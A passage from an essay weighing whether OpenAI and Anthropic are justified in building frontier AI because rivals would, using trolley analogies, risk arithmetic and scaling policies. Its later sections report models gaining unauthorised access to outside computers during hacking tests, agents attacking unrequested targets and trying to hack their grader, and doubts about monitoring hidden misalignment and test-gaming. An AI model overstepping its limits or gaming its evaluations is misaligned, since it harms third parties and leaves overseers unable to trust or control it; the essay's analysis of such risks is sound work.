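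This is a serious reply, but it gives up the argument on which Altman founded the lab. If Google would have done much the same without OpenAI, then OpenAI neither sped Google up nor held it back, and only added a system of its own. Its defenders then need the benefit of early warning to justify the added danger.

Releasing chatbots early gives society more time to prepare for dangerous systems only if it brings those systems forward by less than it brings the chatbots forward. Suppose that without OpenAI the public would have first met capable chatbots in 2025 and dangerous systems would have arrived in 2035, leaving ten years to prepare. If OpenAI brought the chatbots forward by three years and the dangerous systems by two, society would have eleven years, but if it brought the dangerous systems forward by five, society would have only eight.

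Some evidence could help to decide between these accounts:

- **Google's plans from before November 2022.** If Google merely released what it already had, ChatGPT changed what the public saw more than what AI could do. If Google bought far more chips or cut its safety reviews short, ChatGPT sped up the race.
- **The origins of the newer labs.** Anthropic's founders might have left Google to start a company if OpenAI had never existed. Early correspondence with their investors could show how much they depended on what they had learned and the reputations they had made at OpenAI.
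- **What people did with the warning.** Early release is worth more if governments passed laws and researchers found better safety methods because of it, and did so faster than the systems improved.

Much of this is in private files, but so were the 2015 emails until a court case made them public. Even with complete records, people could still disagree, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Altman had never written to Musk.

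The founders couldn't have observed it either, so it would be fairer to judge them by the odds they gave themselves than by what happened alone. In February 2018 Musk thought that even the best available plan, attaching OpenAI to Tesla, had only a small chance of providing a counterweight to Google. If he was right, the chance of displacing Google was smaller still, since a lab can balance a rival without replacing it. If his argument depended on displacing Google, he should have stopped, but he kept looking for ways to catch up.

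### A taxi and an opening bridge

Häggström compares Altman to a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with two family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks an AI company should be even more restrained when it releases a powerful model, because the stakes are far greater, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it endangers. Altman can't claim to be unaware of the danger, since in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

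OpenAI's founding argument depends entirely on a rival, which the example leaves out. Suppose instead that if your driver waits, another driver will seize the car and try the jump with a 4% chance of killing everyone. You might then tell your driver to go, but you would want to know how he could be so sure about the other man and why he hadn't just locked the doors. If he also admitted that the other man would probably try the jump afterwards anyway, you would have little reason to agree.

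Häggström briefly addresses the defence that "someone else will do it". He thinks that companies which combine this defence with the pursuit of profit behave like people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This fairly describes a company that races for money and uses its rivals as an excuse, but not someone who sincerely believes the world will be safer if their lab wins, since they aren't pursuing a private gain at everyone's expense. Häggström's only replies to such a person are that explaining an act doesn't excuse it and, in a separate argument, that nobody has democratic consent to take such risks.

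An agreement that binds both sides is the way out of a prisoner's dilemma, and OpenAI now says it wants one. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported its appeal in September. By the end of November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman were asking the labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step up. They don't propose to stop building AI, so Altman hasn't fully reversed his view that nobody can prevent its development. But if competing labs can agree on limits in 2026, he may have given up on restraint too early in 2015. Few people took the danger seriously then, which would have made an agreement harder to reach, but there were also fewer labs to persuade.

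## Anthropic's bet on having a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start another company building the same technology, so they needed a reason to think that one more lab would make the world safer. The company gives its reason in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document it uses to train its AI model, Claude. It grants that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to develop AI anyway "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company thinks it better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. Unlike most bets, this one would also harm everyone else if it failed.

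The argument has three premises:

- Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
- Having a careful lab at the frontier makes the outcome better.
- Anthropic's own systems are safer than those of the developers it worries about.

Someone who sends a second trolley to stop the first could accept close copies of all three of Anthropic's premises: the first trolley is coming regardless, a second one on the tracks helps, and the second is smaller. So the premises may show that building lowers the total risk, but they can't show that Anthropic only redirects an existing threat. Redirection does require that powerful AI is coming regardless, since nobody can redirect a danger that isn't there. But it also requires that the danger from Claude be the same danger that rival systems pose, and Anthropic doesn't argue for that. The claims about better outcomes and safer systems support a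 different defence, the *ex ante* argument that building improves everyone's prospects.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that, with powerful AI, humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Both could be partly right, if powerful AI is coming eventually, with its timing and builder still undecided. But that would not be enough for Anthropic to claim that it is redirecting an existing threat, since a system that a different company builds ten years later is hardly the same threat.

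### Making rivals safer

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to induce rivals to behave better. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although the passage in the constitution sounds like a plan to displace worse developers. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt and risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

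On this account, the careful lab can lower the total risk without displacing its rival. In the simplified case, the rival's system stays in the world and the careful lab adds its own 5% risk. The total falls below the original 20% only if the lab's example cuts the rival's risk to less than about 15.8%. Influence matters more when there are several rivals. If three rivals each carry an independent 10% risk, their combined risk is 27.1%, and a fourth lab with a 5% risk offsets its own risk if it cuts each rival's to about 8.4%.

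Making a rival's AI system safer is like partly braking a runaway trolley, which needs no justification. But Anthropic does this by building Claude, which is like setting a second trolley in motion. Claude gives the company the standing to pressure its rivals, so it seems to be a mere means to making their systems safer, and Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm forbids harm that a mere means causes directly.

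It therefore matters how much of Anthropic's influence requires a frontier system. Amodei admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds the field up. He adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If Anthropic could do half as much good with a far less dangerous system, it would have to explain why it didn't build that system instead.

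Amodei also thinks the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that good choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, the lab's 5% might shrink to roughly the risk of an ordinary industry, and a constraint against killing would be much less of an obstacle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it.

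### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic once committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company writes that this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

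The policy still contains promises to delay, in two situations. Both concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors at this level have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

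Neither covers a close race against a reckless rival, which is both the simplified case and the situation the "calculated bet" is about. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider pausing.

The company may justify going ahead in such a race by appealing to what it calls marginal risk, arguing that its systems add relatively little to the dangers that other systems unavoidably pose. If it relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must also approve.

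These are sensible conditions, but arguments from marginal risk can mislead even honest people. If four labs each carry an independent 5% risk, as in the earlier example, the total is about 18.5%. Each lab can say that the other three already account for about 14.3%, and that its own system adds only about 4.3 points. Each treats the others' risk as unavoidable, even though the others are building for the same reason.

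Marginal risk also measures how much a lab changes the total risk, whereas a moral constraint concerns what the lab itself does to people. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it adds little to the total.

Reactions to the new policy were mixed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about whether the company broke its promises, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic's influence will have made its rivals less safe.

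### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic and had pushed for it since early 2025, defended it in his own name. He argued that unachievable rules distort a company's judgement, because if admitting that a model is dangerous would stop the company, its staff are under constant pressure to conclude that it isn't. The old policy's next level of safeguards seemed to include protecting models from state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

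Karnofsky also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would fail as a warning. Given the politics of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He compares the situation to a contest in which the leader is the most credible person to offer a draw. He denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than an invitation to cooperate.

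In an interview, again speaking for himself, Karnofsky said that no particular level of capability would determine when he would stop. He would want no part in a model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether a model with that capability was malign, the big question for him would be what a pause could accomplish.

That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to minimise the total risk. But a lab probably won't be able to tell, and in that case his answer permits it to endanger people whenever stopping wouldn't impress anyone. Foot's example of the tyrant suggests otherwise, because someone who refuses to torture one person to save five doesn't have to show that the refusal will change the tyrant's mind. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could one day be right on non-consequentialist grounds too, but he kept his list of the circumstances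 private.

Some critics thought his finances were relevant, since he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. In an essay he published as he left his previous job at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he was franker about the danger than the company is. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it. He thinks everyone who works there should face this.

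Nor does he think that anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows, which he spent much of that year writing up, is to get lucky or to have less powerful AIs solve the problem, quickly and under intense commercial pressure. From there he argues roughly as follows:

1. No private company should be in a position to impose a risk like this on every living person.
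2. The ordinary benefits of AI, such as better medicine, don't currently justify the risk. Even selfish people would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned how to build it more safely.
3. The only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence therefore appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it instead.
4. The solution in principle is for everyone to hold back, with some means of enforcement, until people understand far better how to build it safely.
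5. A wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to do this work, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down alone in the actual world.

Carlsmith adds that people can abuse arguments about what others will do. His example is someone who says that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

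He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he is less sure than he would like, and he notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do otherwise.

If Carlsmith is right, the whole defence depends on what other people would do, but that doesn't settle what kind of defence it is. The SS officer Hans was ready to torture Franz's prisoner, and that did not excuse Franz. What other people would do can matter because it means that building improves everyone's prospects, but then the lab is relying on the *ex ante* argument rather than on redirection.

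Carlsmith answers one moral objection to the company. On some theories of rational choice, people should follow the policy they would want everyone in their position to follow, which here would mean every lab stopping. He replies that some developers apparently intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. This reply helps against the accusation that Anthropic selfishly defects from a cooperative arrangement, but not against the accusation that it would be killing people.

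On constraints themselves, he reports a reasonably strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies, including companies he thinks more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, but he doesn't try to settle the matter. The distinction between redirecting and creating a threat may help explain his intuition. Anthropic was going to train new versions of Claude with or without him, and someone who makes an existing project less dangerous creates no new threat, much as if they had joined a rival to improve its safety. An employee can therefore have a better defence than the employer, which chose to build the system the employee makes safer. The employee's defence is incomplete, though, because a better-behaved Claude is also easier to sell, and its sales pay for the next model.

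### Norms that others have already broken

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander tries to work out which rules still bind people when others ignore them. He begins with the idea that you should act as if everyone would follow your example. This rules out assassinating elected leaders, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. So he considers a weaker rule, against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it also lets a blogger spread misinformation, since plenty of others already do.

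His final version forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm has broken down so badly that following it would let your enemy take advantage of you. Ukraine may still keep its army, but the blogger must be honest, because an honest blog can succeed even when others lie. Alexander admits that he can't say how much you would have to lose before the norm stopped applying, and that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has already collapsed.

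By this test, it is acceptable to support the most responsible AI companies, because the norm against building frontier AI has collapsed and doing so betrays nobody who is holding back. Even if the test is sound, it fits an AI lab less well than it fits Ukraine. Ukraine's army defends Ukrainians against the army that would take advantage of them. A lab that stays out loses customers and influence, but to justify entering, it has to show that the public would lose too. The test also gets easier to pass with every company that enters, since a lab founded in 2026 could cite Anthropic as evidence that the norm no longer works.

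Alexander concedes that his test would also let someone become a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard. The guard's excuse is in some ways better than the lab's, because the guard is certain to displace someone worse and harms only prisoners whom the other guard would have harmed more. If it is still wrong to take the job, then those two facts are not enough to justify doing harm.

But the guard has to be brutal on purpose, while Anthropic's plan works best if Claude never hurts anyone. A closer comparison is a driver who takes a job delivering explosives through a city because the only other applicant drinks. This driver also puts people at risk, but we would probably be grateful to have them instead of the other applicant. Part of the reason is that the city has decided to allow the deliveries and set rules for them, whereas nobody has made that decision about superintelligence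 on the public's behalf.

One reply to Alexander argues that such rules have to depend on what a person believes. A guest who smashes a host's glass on purpose breaks a rule, but one who drops it by accident does not. In the same way, a rule against supporting a company that may cause extinction would apply only to people who think the company is likely to cause it. Otherwise, the reply argues, the rule is really consequentialism. A commenter objected that rules exist partly to coordinate people who disagree, so they must also apply to people who believe an exception is justified.

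The appeal to beliefs does little to defend Anthropic, since its leaders say that the technology could be catastrophic. It better defends a reckless rival who sincerely thinks the danger is science fiction, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect people from such rivals. We would not excuse a drunk driver who was sure that alcohol improved his reflexes. Belief also cannot turn a new threat into a redirected one. A lab that wrongly believes a rival is about to release a deadly system may deserve less blame for building its own, but its system is still a new threat.

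### A less dangerous way to murder Bob

A dispute in 2025 came closer to the question of redirection. Mikhail Samin argued that Anthropic's policy work contradicted its reason for existing. He thought a lab that justifies itself by its power to win good regulation shouldn't oppose and misrepresent a safety bill that New York's legislature had just passed. Anthropic's Jack Clark had objected that parts of the bill were unclear, that 72 hours was too little time to report an incident, and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. The bill's author answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, and that courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe violations. If Anthropic's influence is what justifies the lab, how it uses that influence is part of the moral case, though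 one disagreement about drafting doesn't show that the influence is harmful.

In the argument that followed, Ben Pace, who helps run the forum where it took place, said that it would be wrong to race towards a likely extinction even if doing so seemed to have better consequences. He argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who was defending plans like Anthropic's more than he was defending the company, thought the word "murder" obscured the issue. He gave the example of a surgeon's risky operation on a dying patient, and Pace answered that surgeons need the patient's consent.

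Nanda is right that intention matters, and nobody at Anthropic intends to kill Bob. But consent is still needed without that intention, as Pace says. Neither example involves redirecting an existing threat, though, because even the surgeon's knife is a new threat to the patient.

Nanda accepted that a lab would be highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction, since it could eliminate the risk by stopping. Anthropic can't do that, because others would continue. Pace compared this reasoning to that of a general who says war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one. He also thought that if Anthropic shut down for fear of causing extinction, the shock would make many people take the danger seriously. Karnofsky expects the opposite from a pause, and neither had a real example to support his prediction.

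Pace described a lab that he might regard as morally murky rather than plainly evil. It would loudly announce that it was building a potential doomsday machine, and lobby hard for governments to shut down its whole industry. Another participant said this would be something like asking for consent. It would be more honest than seeking customers while playing down the danger. But the public would not be consenting just because it heard the warning and failed to pass a law, any more than a patient consents to surgery by failing to leave the hospital in time.

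Another suggestion was that a lab might race responsibly by releasing models only after its top competitor had released equally capable ones, and charging slightly less. Such a lab would take customers from its competitor without advancing the frontier. It would do less to provoke the race, but its own system would still be a second threat.

Alexander asks whether a norm still works, Karnofsky asks what a pause would achieve, and Carlsmith asks whether anything except the behaviour of others could justify building. None of them asks whether Anthropic's system and its rivals' systems are the same threat. Their answers matter, but someone could accept all of them and still not know whether Anthropic is more like the bystander at the switch or the one who sends the second trolley.

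### Whether Anthropic's systems are safer

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own harmful aims as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating partly on the claims that the company's models probably can't do much in secret and that severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims at odds with what their makers want, is very unlikely. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such aims in every setting.

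Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

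This matters a lot for the "calculated bet" because the careful lab in the simplified case has its 5% as a result of being careful. If Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, then a reckless developer's equally limited models are safe for the same reason, and both developers lose that protection as their models become more capable.

METR has had similar doubts about a related danger, that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those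 models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Claude has also sometimes exceeded its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions during hacking tests when the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

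*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei calls the incidents at other companies, including his own, less severe. This is some evidence that Anthropic's models are safer, but it comes from a competitor of OpenAI and rests on a handful of events. Counting incidents would be no fairer, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more of them.

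Anthropic's argument depends on a comparison between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step towards one, since it assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

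Anthropic's systems may still be safer than its rivals'. The company publishes a good deal about its failures, and a rival's silence about its own is not evidence of safety. But as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If the careful lab's own risk were 10% instead of 5%, its example would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% just to keep the total risk from rising.

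### Does the defence create a duty to seek a slowdown?

If a lab's only good reason to build AI is that others will, it should want that to change. An agreement that slowed every developer down would reduce the danger from the rival without creating a new one, much as shooting a murderer in the leg can stop him without killing him. A lab that could help bring about such an agreement but didn't try couldn't justify building by saying it had no better option.

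In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, in three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support.

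In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal goes well beyond the request in the July letter and would restrain Anthropic as well as its rivals.

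If a slowdown agreement halved both risks in the simplified case, to 10% for the rival and 2.5% for the careful lab, the total risk would be 12.25%. If the careful lab instead raced and pushed the rival's own risk up to 25%, the total would be lower than that only if the lab had more than about a 69% chance of displacing the rival. Even if racing left the rival's risk at 20%, the lab would need a chance above about 62%. The halving is a guess, but the example shows why a lab with a modest chance of displacing its rival should prefer an agreement even if it cares only about the total risk.

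Critics can fairly ask why the call came so late. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. That is a good reason not to have paused then, but a weaker one for not starting work on an agreement, since negotiating one and learning to verify it could take years.

It is also unclear how much the company would give up. Amodei writes that developers could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that AI companies should police themselves. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. But rivals are more likely to accept an agreement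 that doesn't ruin them, and if Karnofsky is right about who can credibly offer a draw, the leader is the right company to propose one. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it supported a limit that took away its lead.

Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first of these arguments is about rivals. Carlsmith thinks the benefits can't currently justify the risk, so he and Amodei disagree largely about whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely. METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had shown this even for the models it had in July.

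There are signs that developers can choose their pace. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. The more developers can slow down together, the less any of them can claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. If a law bound every developer to the same careful standard, Anthropic could no longer point to a reckless rival and would have to justify any remaining risk by the good its own systems do.
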